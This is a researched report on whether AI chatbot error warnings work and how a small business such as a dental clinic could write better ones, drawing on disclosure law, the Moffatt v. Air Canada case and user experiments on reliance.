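These experiments were all short. The medical students judged three cases, and participants in the logic and estimation experiment answered four questions. Someone who gets ten replies a day from a chatbot with a permanent warning is shown that warning about 3,650 times a year. Bo, Wan and Anderson caution that a fixed disclaimer may stop working because of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded. They expect disclaimers to work best on new users or in brief exchanges. The cookie-banner research followed people for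 only a week, so it does not settle whether warnings lose their effect over time.

People who follow a warning and check a chatbot's answers can also learn to ignore it, because they rarely find errors. In the receptionist's imagined test, the chatbot got 6% of all questions wrong, so a patient who checked ten of its answers would have about a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) of finding them all correct. If she asked only about opening hours and bookings, where the test found no errors, she would probably never catch one. She would reasonably conclude that checking was a waste of time, and when she then asked about the crown, she would see the same warning she had learned to ignore. The problem gets worse as chatbots improve. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding all ten answers correct rises to 90%.

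Past exposure to warnings also makes the experiments harder to interpret. Just over half of the participants in the logic and estimation experiment used AI chatbots at least weekly, and many of them, including people in the control group, must have seen similar warnings. For them, the experiment measured only the effect of one more warning. A finding that OpenAI's sentence has no effect could mean that it never influenced anyone, that it changed people's behavior long ago, or that people no longer notice it. A 15-minute experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

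Few patients use a dental clinic's chatbot often enough to tire of its own warning. But if the clinic copies OpenAI's wording, patients who use ChatGPT every day may recognise the sentence and skip it. A differently worded warning might get more attention, though none of these experiments tested that.

### The missing field study

None of these experiments followed the customers of a real business who had something at stake. Blanchard and colleagues recommend that future studies of organisations' chatbots separately measure how sceptical users are, whether they try to verify answers, whether they succeed, and how far they rely on the chatbot. A vendor that supplies the same booking chatbot to many clinics could run such a study.

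The trial would randomly assign each patient to a chat window with or without the general error warning and keep them there for a year, to show whether any effect wears off. Both groups would still see that they were chatting with an AI. Since none of the laws discussed earlier requires the general warning, the vendor could lawfully leave it out for one group. The chat logs would show whether patients asked the chatbot to confirm its answer or tapped the phone number. A short question after a random sample of chats could measure doubt. Reception could note which callers had come from the chatbot and whether they ended the call with the right answer, and the appointment book would show who had booked treatment without checking.

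Someone would also have to mark the chatbot's answers, because the effect on over-reliance is visible only when the chatbot is wrong. This determines how large the study must be. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of wrong answers needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of wrong answers that patients follow without and with the warning. With 56% and 44%, the figures from the logic questions, this gives about 270 wrong answers per group. If 15% of replies on prices and insurance are wrong, the study needs about 3,600 such questions. A clinic that receives 50 a month would take six years to collect them, while a vendor with 100 clinics of that size would need less than a month. Marking them at two minutes each would take 120 hours. The real number would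 be higher, because the researchers would not find out what every patient did.

Clinic staff would have to correct each wrong answer as soon as they found it, so the study could record what patients did in the first day or two but not what they eventually paid. The vendor would also have to publish how often its chatbot misled people, and few vendors would volunteer to do that, judging by the New York employers who paid for bias audits and then declined to post them.

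## Who uses the notices if customers do not?

Omri Ben-Shahar, the law professor whose simplified privacy notices made no difference to survey respondents, thinks little would be lost if lawmakers stopped requiring notices. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) summarises the book of the same name that he wrote with Carl Schneider. They write that mandated disclosure, in which the law makes a business give people information instead of telling it how to behave, may be "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law". In an earlier article, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) argued that mandated disclosure often harms the people it is meant to help.

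They argue partly that people skip long and complicated texts. Ben-Shahar adds an "accumulation problem", which arises even if every notice is short and clear. An American regulator once redesigned a mortgage form, and the new version did well in laboratory tests. But a borrower closing a mortgage receives at least 50 forms, easily more than 100 pages, and no single agency has the authority to reduce the total. Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to a common pasture that lawmakers overgraze, since each new notice leaves less attention for the others. A dental patient may likewise meet a cookie banner, a privacy link and a line about AI before she can ask about treatment.

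The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach by ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work. *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* adds that Americans may never get the stricter laws that critics prefer to notices. A third reply, Calo's (2012) *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, matters more for AI notices. Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge a notice mainly by whether customers decide better, but Calo points out that officials, campaigners and journalists read notices too, and that a business may change its practices while writing one. Ben-Shahar answers that experts who digest information for the public mostly do so without the notices.

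### What a firm learns by writing

From July 2001, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act required American financial institutions to send customers a privacy notice at least once a year. ITIF estimated the cost in *Bank Privacy Notices Cost Consumers Over $700M Annually* (2012). Customers could reply to stop some of the data sharing, but estimates of how many did ranged from under 1% to about 5%.

Swire (2002), who was the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy when Congress passed the act, argued in *The Surprising Virtues of the New Financial Privacy Law* that the notices would have been worthwhile even if no customer had replied, because banks had to find out where their data went before they could describe it. Many banks discovered practices that they then decided to change. Bank of America, for example, stopped sharing customers' data with outside companies. Many institutions also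 put somebody in charge of privacy for the first time.

Swire's evidence is mostly his own conversations with people in the industry, and a survey of company directors points the other way. When American regulators required companies to disclose pay policies that created serious risks, 91% of directors said that reviewing those policies had not surprised them and 2% said it had, according to Fortune's *Do Disclosure Rules Actually Work* (2010). Fortune found this troubling because pay that rewarded excessive risk had helped cause the financial crisis. Most of these boards may have had nothing to discover, or they may not have looked hard.

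The most systematic evidence comes from *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (2026), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the law professors Timothy Lytton and Anne Tucker. They interviewed 20 mutual-fund professionals, whose funds held more than a quarter of the $34 trillion American market. The interviewees readily admitted that few ordinary investors read a prospectus, the document in which a fund describes its strategy and risks. But fund lawyers used it to rein in managers who drifted from the stated strategy, and revising it each year made departments compare the text with what they were doing. The finding is more credible because Lytton and Tucker did not start with this theory, but people who produce disclosures for a living may overrate them. The discipline also depends on lawyers inside the firm, credible enforcement and the threat of shareholder lawsuits, and a nine-person clinic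 has no lawyers or shareholders monitoring it.

California's Proposition 65 is a closer parallel for a small firm. It makes businesses post a warning if their products or premises may contain any of several hundred chemicals linked to cancer or birth defects. Calo reports that some businesses only then discovered they were using a listed chemical, and dropped it because they didn't need it. The makers of Liquid Paper, a correction fluid, changed their formula. A dentist who had to list every AI system in her clinic might similarly discover that her telephone software also guesses callers' moods. That is plausible, but none of this research looked at AI notices or at firms as small as hers.

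Any such benefit also depends on what the firm has to write. Swire thought a short notice would do far less than a detailed one to make a company examine itself, and would be too general to enforce. He therefore proposed a short notice for customers and a detailed one for everybody else. A clinic can copy a notice saying that its chatbot is an AI without learning anything about the chatbot, but it has to test the chatbot before writing a statement of its limitations.

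### Enforcers need a definite claim

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. Calo wrote in 2012 that most of the agency's privacy enforcement used a company's own notice as evidence that the company had violated users' expectations. Campaigners read the notices for the same purpose. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, for example, routinely quotes privacy policies in its complaints to the Commission.

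A vague notice gives outsiders no definite statement to compare with what the company does. Companies usually describe their practices in general, noncommittal language, partly because official guidance tells them to write for lay readers.

Pieces Technologies, a Texas AI company whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, did advertise a definite figure, a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General investigated and concluded that such figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. By the rule of thumb from the clinic's test, a company would need about 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe error to support that rate. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing and that its agreement with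 the state was not a financial settlement. Cozen O'Connor's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG* reports that the company must now disclose any known risk of error in its marketing and explain what its figures mean and how it calculates them.

If Pieces had published only "AI can make mistakes", the state would have had no number to challenge. Such enforcement therefore gives cautious firms a reason to prefer vague warnings that nobody can prove false. The settlement suggests that firms can avoid this problem by publishing the method along with the figure. "85% accurate" may become false if the chatbot's performance changes, but "Wrong on 6 of 40 insurance questions we asked in March" will stay true.

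The Italian competition authority, AGCM, acted on information that AI companies had left out. On 30 April 2026, it announced that it had accepted commitments from DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI, including permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window about the risk of hallucinations (AGCM, 2026). DeepSeek also agreed to invest in reducing hallucinations. The authority closed the cases without finding an infringement or imposing fines, but it made the commitments binding (PPC Land, *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*, 2026). NOVA AI is the closest of the three to a deployer, because it built its service on other companies' models (BDK Advokati, *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, 2025).

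The Italian authority obtained a general error warning, a type of notice that has had weak and mixed effects on users in experiments. The authority can easily check that the warning is on the screen, but it would need a study to find out whether the warning helps anyone.

### What Air Canada's chatbot said

Customers can also use a company's statements against it in court. The best-known chatbot case began on 11 November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website that day for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had travelled could still get the reduced rate if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

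The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page of the website. That page contradicted the chatbot's answer, stating that the policy did not apply to requests made after travel.

Moffatt also phoned the airline and learned that the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. There is no evidence that the agent said whether late applications were possible. Moffatt bought full-price tickets for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the partial refund on 17 November. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

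Moffatt went without a lawyer to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a customer must show that

- the business owed the customer a duty of care,
- it said something untrue, inaccurate or misleading,
- it did so negligently,
- the customer reasonably relied on the statement, and
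- the customer lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Its defence based on contract terms also failed because it never produced them. The tribunal ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

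### Would a warning have protected the airline?

The decision does not mention any warning beside the chatbot, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether one would have helped the airline. "This chatbot can make mistakes" would have helped most on the question of reasonable reliance. The tribunal found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one section of the website was accurate and another was not, and a warning would have given Moffatt a reason to doubt the chatbot.

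A general AI warning would probably not have protected Air Canada. Its wrong answer already linked to the correct rule, which was more useful than a warning, and the tribunal still found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the answer. A general warning doesn't contain the correct rule or single out the doubtful answer. It also doesn't show that the airline took care over accuracy, the other main point in dispute. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that disclosure appears to give organisations only limited protection. They compare the case with those of lawyers whom courts punished for filing citations that an AI had invented. In both, responsibility seemed to depend on whether anyone had checked the AI's output.

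A limitation statement might protect the dental clinic better. A patient who had read "This chatbot often gets insurance cover wrong. Please phone reception" would find it harder to argue that she reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer about her crown. But the same notice would prove that the clinic knew about the fault, and a tribunal might ask why the chatbot was still answering insurance questions. The clinic would be safest having the chatbot send those questions to reception.

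A contract term that excludes liability is another possibility. In an email exchange among legal scholars, including Daly (2024), one asked whether Air Canada's unseen terms would have been enforceable against a consumer, which the tribunal did not need to decide.

The case is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), another scholar on the same mailing list, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that it isn't clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Whether it did matters little for the clinic, because the tribunal's reasoning applies to any text on a company's website.

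Moffatt also won without any AI notice. The important evidence was a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and the airline's own page showed that the reply was wrong. A patient with a screenshot and her insurance booklet could bring the same kind of claim against a clinic that had posted no notice.

### Restaurant grades and better suppliers

Disclosure might also make businesses improve what they sell, and restaurant hygiene grades are the classic example. Since 1997, inspectors in Los Angeles County have scored restaurants on a 100-point checklist, and restaurants have displayed the resulting A, B or C in the window. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) report that the economists Jin and Leslie found that restaurants with high grades took in more money, those with a C took in less, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related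 illnesses.

In a later reanalysis, Daniel Ho and colleagues dispute the health result. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness was likely to fall anyway. They found the same apparent improvement in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The grades may still have changed where people ate, but the fall in illness is no longer reliable evidence that disclosure improves quality.

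Fung and colleagues separate a policy's effects from its effectiveness, since a notice can change what people do without achieving its purpose. Food labels, for example, led some dieters to buy products that were low in fat but high in calories. Fung and colleagues argue that disclosure is generally effective only when both the people who use the information and the organisations that disclose it build it into their routines. With restaurant hygiene grades, diners see the grade at the door as they decide where to eat and can compare it with the one next door, and managers quickly notice when takings fall.

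State laws that made hospitals report errors failed by the same standard, and had done little for patients' safety by 2004. Often nobody noticed the error, telling one from an unavoidable complication took expert judgement, and patients still chose hospitals on the advice of doctors and family. Mistakes by a clinic's chatbot are more like hospital errors than like a dirty kitchen. No inspector grades the chatbot, the patient is usually the only person present when it gets her plan wrong, and she did not choose it. In *Full Disclosure*, a wider study of 18 disclosure policies, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

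The grading idea fits the clinic's own choice of chatbot better. The clinic buys rarely, has time to compare products and can go to another vendor. If vendors all reported results on the same set of insurance questions, those with poor results could lose sales. Vendors would also have to report how often the chatbot declined to answer, because they could otherwise cut its error rate by sending nearly everyone to reception. Fung and colleagues describe a similar tactic among manufacturers who had to report toxic emissions. Total releases fell, but some firms may have switched to unlisted chemicals that could have been more toxic.

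### Software that reads for the customer

An AI assistant can read a 3,000-word policy in seconds and does not get tired of notices, so it might overcome both of the problems Ben-Shahar describes, overload and accumulation.

Language models made mistakes in both the study of Swiss and EU privacy policies and the study of cookie banners. GPT-5 did worst on automated decisions, the item closest to an AI notice. Neither study tested whether customers who got an AI summary understood more or made better decisions.

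An assistant can add little to "AI can make mistakes". To help the dental patient, it would need to find these facts in the clinic's notice:

- which chatbot the clinic uses, and who supplies it
- when somebody last tested it, and on what kinds of question
- how many answers were wrong in each category
- where to get a reliable answer

The clinic should publish this as ordinary text on a page that anyone can open. If it also published the rules of the insurance plans it accepts, a patient's AI assistant could check the chatbot's answer against them. In Moffatt's case, software that followed the link in the reply could have found the contradiction before Moffatt paid for the tickets. But the patient would have to be using such an assistant when she talked to the chatbot.

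Ben-Shahar's claim that experts don't need the notices is weakest for small deployers. Reviewers can test a popular phone or a leading language model, but nobody will review the chatbot of one dental clinic, with its own documents and insurance plans. An assistant can learn how that chatbot performs only if the clinic or its vendor publishes test results.

### A firm that nobody watches

Regulators, campaigners and journalists have little reason to read a nine-person clinic's notice. The reader most likely to hold the clinic to account is a patient who has lost money. Under the earlier assumptions, patients ask 50 questions a month about prices and insurance, 15% of the answers are wrong, and patients follow 40% of those. That makes three misled patients a month, or 36 a year. If each loses €300 and one in 50 makes a claim, the clinic would pay about €216 a year on average. Testing the chatbot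 with 100 questions, and repeating the 40 on prices and insurance three times during the year, would take a little over seven hours and cost about €180 at €25 an hour.

On these invented figures, avoiding claims barely covers the cost of testing. The clinic has a better reason to test if some of the other patients quietly move to another dentist. Either way, most of the benefit comes from running the test and fixing what it finds. A duty to publish the result would help by ensuring that somebody ran the test, but the clinic could meet a duty to post a stock sentence without testing anything.

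Regulators can watch a vendor more easily than they can watch clinics, because one company may supply the same chatbot to hundreds of them. Getting the vendor to correct its product or documentation would reach all those clinics at once, as the Italian authority's action reached every Italian user of three chatbots. A clinic can also ask for the vendor's test results before it signs, when it still has some bargaining power.

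Swire suggested a cheap way to make small firms' notices more useful to outsiders. Regulators would put every bank's privacy policy on one searchable website, with a dated record of changes, so that journalists, watchdogs and customers could compare them. A similar register of hiring audits would have spared the researchers in New York most of their search. With a register of AI notices, a researcher could find every clinic that used the same vendor's chatbot and see whether they all reported trouble with insurance.

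## Which notice designs could convey a system's real limits?

A clinic that has tested its chatbot still has to present the results in a form patients can use. Researchers have tried descriptions of where an AI fails, cues inside each answer, quality scores and short cards. Each design should help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which the appropriate reliance ratio measures.

### Saying where the AI fails

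*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing a limitation statement. In it, 225 American online workers each classified 30 items, either judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, sorting satellite photographs, or identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's suggestion for every item, and a third saw the suggestions plus, on ten of the items, a sentence about the AI's record with items of that kind, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

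The researchers wrote the AI's suggestions in advance so that everyone would see the same number of errors. The suggestions were right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 items from the AI's two weak spots. For hotel reviews, the weak spots were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For birds, they were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers. Because the study used no real model, newer models don't make its result outdated as they would a 2023 chatbot test, although people's habits with AI may have changed.

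Workers who saw the descriptions classified more reviews and birds correctly than people working alone, by 6 to 22 percentage points for reviews and 0 to 16 for birds. But they did not do significantly better overall than people who saw the same suggestions without descriptions, which is the comparison that matters for a notice. The descriptions made no difference for satellite photographs, probably because people already classified about 90% of them correctly on their own. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Blanchard and colleagues' review says such descriptions improved error verification and appropriate reliance across three domains, which overstates these results.

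The descriptions clearly helped people identify the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's suggestion did worse on them than people with no AI, and adding a description removed that harm. Someone who knows that the AI mixes up two woodpeckers can look at the picture again.

For the hotel reviews, the descriptions did not improve accuracy on the short or excitable ones. This is surprising because each review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is wrong four times in five, a reader who reverses its answers will be right four times in five. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. The dental patient is in a similar position. She cannot work out her plan's terms by studying the chatbot's answer more closely, so a notice that gives only an error rate does not help her find them.

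People judging reviews also needed practice to benefit from the descriptions. They started at about the same accuracy as people without descriptions and did better only as they worked through the 30 items. A patient with one question about a crown gets no such practice, so her notice has to make sense the first time she reads it.

Cabrera and colleagues designed their descriptions to be actionable, simple and significant. To avoid alarm fatigue, "significant" descriptions cover only failures that are common or have serious consequences. Workers with and without descriptions rated the AI as equally trustworthy and helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected any effect.

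### Which failures deserve a sentence?

Later research on language models has had mixed results. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used software to find patterns in an AI's mistakes, then taught people those patterns. The lessons improved people's accuracy when they worked with an image-recognition model, but not when they answered exam questions with GPT-3.5. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why the lessons hadn't helped with GPT-3.5 in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

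Stringham and colleagues proposed two measures for deciding whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

A group with high coverage accounts for many of the mistakes. But a group as broad as "complex problem solving" could include most of the mistakes and many right answers, so the error ratio also has to be reasonably high. The researchers required a ratio of at least 0.5, which means at least one wrong answer for every two right ones.

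In the clinic's imagined test, the chatbot got 6 of 40 questions on prices and insurance wrong and made no other mistakes. That group has a coverage of 100% and an error ratio of 6 ÷ 34, or 0.18. If all six errors were among 20 insurance questions, "insurance" alone would have the same coverage and an error ratio of 0.43. Both ratios are below 0.5, but the researchers say the bar should depend on the stakes, and even a ratio of 0.33 might warrant a warning in medical diagnosis. The bar for questions about the price of a crown falls somewhere between 0.33 and 0.5.

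They found groups that passed the bar for several older models. On school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. The other 89% of GPT-4o's errors were scattered among skills where it was usually right. If this pattern holds for newer models, a good system's mistakes will become harder to sum up in a sentence. A clinic's chatbot may be an easier case, since many of its problems come from the clinic's own documents.

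Software did not reliably find the known patterns. A simple prompt to a language model came close, but the method from 2023 did not, which may be one reason the earlier lessons failed. The receptionist knows what patients ask and which plans look alike, and so may be better able to find the pattern than either method.

Stringham and colleagues also changed what they measured, from people's accuracy with the model's help to how well people predicted when the model would be wrong. In their user study, people who had learned the failure patterns became better at these predictions, on a task where accuracy had not shown a benefit. Someone can rightly distrust an answer and still get the question wrong because they don't know the right one. A patient at the clinic who doubts the chatbot can ask somebody who does know, so knowing better when to doubt it is more likely to lead to a better decision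 there.

### Cues inside the answer

Cues inside an answer can vary from one reply to the next, while a description of weak spots is the same for everyone who asks about insurance. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested two common cues, explanations and source links, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions with answers from "Theta", a fictional assistant. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable links, both or neither.

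| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and source links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

The last column is the appropriate reliance ratio. Where it is below 1, people accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer, so the wrong answers often sounded more likely.

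Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, and made them more confident and less curious. When the answer was right, 71% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if it came without an explanation, compared with 28% if it came with one. A chatbot that explains at length why a plan covers crowns may therefore discourage the patient from phoning.

Source links were the only cue that moved people in the right direction on both right and wrong answers, but people could still barely tell the two apart (a ratio of 1.08). Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who saw links but ignored them. People chose whether to click, so the clickers may simply have been more careful. They still usually got the question wrong, although the links led to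 real pages that were mostly accurate.

Air Canada's chatbot also linked to the right rule, but Jake Moffatt still relied on its answer. A clinic could do better by putting the useful part of the source in the reply itself. If the reply began "From the 2025 booklet for Plan A", a patient with Plan B or a newer booklet could spot the mistake without clicking anything. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest placing sources above the explanation, because a convincing explanation seems to reduce people's interest in checking.

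People were also more careful when an answer contradicted itself. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations did so. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil 213 million people and the continent about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance on particular questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. The researchers suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. A vendor could also have the system answer each insurance question several times and send the patient to reception whenever the answers disagreed. That would miss an error the system repeats every time, such as reading from the wrong plan's booklet.

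The wording of an answer can have a far larger effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared phrases that a model might put before a trivia answer. When the answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 4% of people relied on it, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's".

Such phrases help only if they match how often the system is right. If the clinic's chatbot began every insurance answer with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", almost nobody would rely on the six wrong answers in the test, but almost nobody would rely on the 34 right ones either. It would be more honest to have the chatbot send everyone to reception. Kim and colleagues, describing earlier work that includes their own experiment on first-person and impersonal doubt in medical answers, report that some kinds of uncertainty information help people rely on AI appropriately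 and others do not. Blanchard and colleagues cite research with better results, in which explanations that reflected the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between how sure people were and how often the model was right.

Highlighting uncertain words is a more technical version of the same idea. It reduced over-reliance in an earlier study of people searching for information. Of the three changes Bo, Wan and Anderson compared, it had the least effect on reliance, and it made people think worse of the advice. They point out that the highlighting reflects the model's confidence in each word, not whether the statement is true. If the dental chatbot has picked the booklet for the wrong plan, the model can copy "80%" from it with complete confidence, and the figure that misleads the patient won't be highlighted.

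### Scores for comparing products

A quality score could help clinics choose among chatbots. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market to see how people use such scores. They based it on the economic theory of the "market for lemons", in which bad products drive out good ones because buyers cannot tell them apart.

The study's 330 participants judged skin images for signs of cancer, loan applications and hotel reviews, in ten rounds each. In every round they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. They earned a bonus for each correct decision and learned straight away whether it was correct. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and participants did not know how many.

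Some participants saw only the systems' names, and others saw an accuracy score for each system. A low score always meant a bad system, but a third of the bad systems also scored highly, like a product that does well on a benchmark and badly in use.

Under this set-up, the middle columns of the table show how often a system would be right if a person picked it at random, either from all the systems or only from those with high scores. The researchers assumed that people deciding for themselves would be right about 55% of the time.

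| Bad systems in the market | Picked at random | Picked by score | Extra correct decisions in ten when people saw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

People who saw scores used AI about as often as people who didn't, but they chose better systems. The benefit shrank as bad systems became more common, because a high score then meant less. In the worst market, three of the four high-scoring systems were bad, and people would have done best not to use AI. Across the groups with and without scores, people there still handed over about a third of their decisions to AI.

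Another 30 people entered the worst market with full information, including a rating of the quality of each system's training data. That rating was enough to identify the one good system every time, yet they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, which lost them about five correct answers in thirty. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI. Thirty people are too few for a precise figure, and a market with nine bad systems out of ten may itself have discouraged them from delegating.

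A vendor's overall accuracy score would help a clinic avoid the worst chatbots, but some poor ones would pass, so the clinic should still ask how the product handles the insurance plans the clinic accepts. The result from the group with full information also applies to patients. A patient may know that the chatbot has answered every question about opening hours correctly and still prefer to phone. Accurate information will not lead everyone to use a good system, so a notice that conveys only bad news is likely to deter even more patients who could benefit from it.

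### A one-page card

Short cards are meant to fit everything important on a single page. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, used focus groups to help design one that lists an AI system's purpose and benefits, its risks and the steps taken against them, its data and accuracy, and how to report a problem. They tested it on 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 people chosen to resemble the American public. The test covered two systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. Each participant used the card for one and a full report for the other, then wrote an email arguing for or against the system.

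| Group | Email quality out of 5, report | Email quality out of 5, card | Time, report | Time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card, and 70% of the public preferred it. Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document the writer had used. They gave high marks for a clear recommendation and for arguments about risks, benefits and safeguards. Since the card used similar headings, people could score well by copying one point from each box.

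The task also had no correct answer, because participants could recommend or reject either system, so the experiment can't show that a card helps anyone recognise a wrong answer. It does show that people find and use information more easily on a card than in a report, much as the studies of standardised privacy labels did. A patient asking the chatbot about a crown does not need a page on its purpose and safeguards, but the same format could be useful to the clinic owner, who has to compare vendors and explain her choice. Some participants found that the card had too little detail for a complex decision, so she would also want the full test results.

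### Why "3 in 10" often works better than "30%"

Bogucka and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who are less comfortable with numbers understood risks better as frequencies, such as "3 out of 10", than as percentages, such as "30%". One likely reason is that a frequency makes clear what was counted. "The chatbot is 85% accurate on insurance" could mean that 85 of 100 answers are right, that each answer is mostly right, or that the chatbot is 85% sure. "6 of 40 answers were wrong" has only one sensible reading, and the reader can picture six wrong answers among 40.

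The same research supports giving absolute figures rather than relative ones. The clinic's chatbot has an error rate of 15% on insurance and prices and 6% overall. The clinic could truthfully write only that the chatbot is wrong two and a half times as often on insurance and prices as it is overall, but a patient would not learn from this whether errors are rare or common.

People find it hard to compare frequencies such as "6 of 40" and "2 of 15", so a clinic that publishes several results should use the same total for each where it can. "About 1 in 7" is easier to grasp than "6 of 40", but it sounds like a settled rate, when the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. "15 in 100" would be worse because it suggests that somebody asked a hundred such questions.

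### A notice built from the clinic's test

A typical error warning for the clinic's chatbot would read:

> AI can make mistakes. Please check important information.

The clinic could use its test results to write this instead:

> Ask me about hours and bookings. Confirm prices and insurance with reception: in our test, 6 of 40 such answers were wrong.

Both notices would follow the line that tells patients they are chatting with an AI. The longer one has 22 words and takes about five seconds to read. It is an untested proposal, and the research behind each part is about something slightly different.

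The notice opens with hours and bookings, where the receptionist found no errors, because a warning alone could drive people away from good answers.

The notice "Confirm prices and insurance with reception" gives patients an instruction because an error rate alone did not help Cabrera and colleagues' participants with hotel reviews. It also directs patients to a source other than the chatbot and uses their own words, "prices" and "insurance". A notice about insurance alone would spare people who only want the price of a cleaning, but the clinic would need more than 20 insurance questions before it could safely tell everyone else to stop checking.

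Including the number, 6 of 40, shows that the clinic has looked for mistakes, which a patient could doubt if the notice only said "may be wrong". But the number might also backfire, because an error rate of 15% is much lower than the 60% and 80% rates of the weak spots in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment. A patient could read "6 of 40", think that 34 of 40 is good odds, and book the crown. The clinic might do better without the number, and this is the part of the wording that most needs testing.

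The words "in our test" keep the statement true after the chatbot changes. The clinic should link them to a page with the test's date, questions and results. The AI users whom Cao and colleagues interviewed about privacy and security wanted this kind of information on demand, as well as independent evaluations. A clinic's test of its own chatbot is not independent, but patients can at least see how the clinic did it.

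The full notice should appear when the chat opens. Its second sentence should appear again, with a phone button, directly above any reply about prices or insurance, when the patient needs it. Replies about opening hours should carry no warning, so that the reminder stays rare enough to notice. The software would need a rule to recognise questions about prices or insurance, such as a list of plan names and words like "cost" and "cover". Testing the rule on the receptionist's 40 questions can show how many it misses. A missed question is risky because a patient who has seen the reminder on other replies may assume that a reply without it is safe.

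If the clinic is closed, the button should let patients request a callback. Otherwise, someone with toothache on a Sunday evening may rely on the answer because she has no better one.

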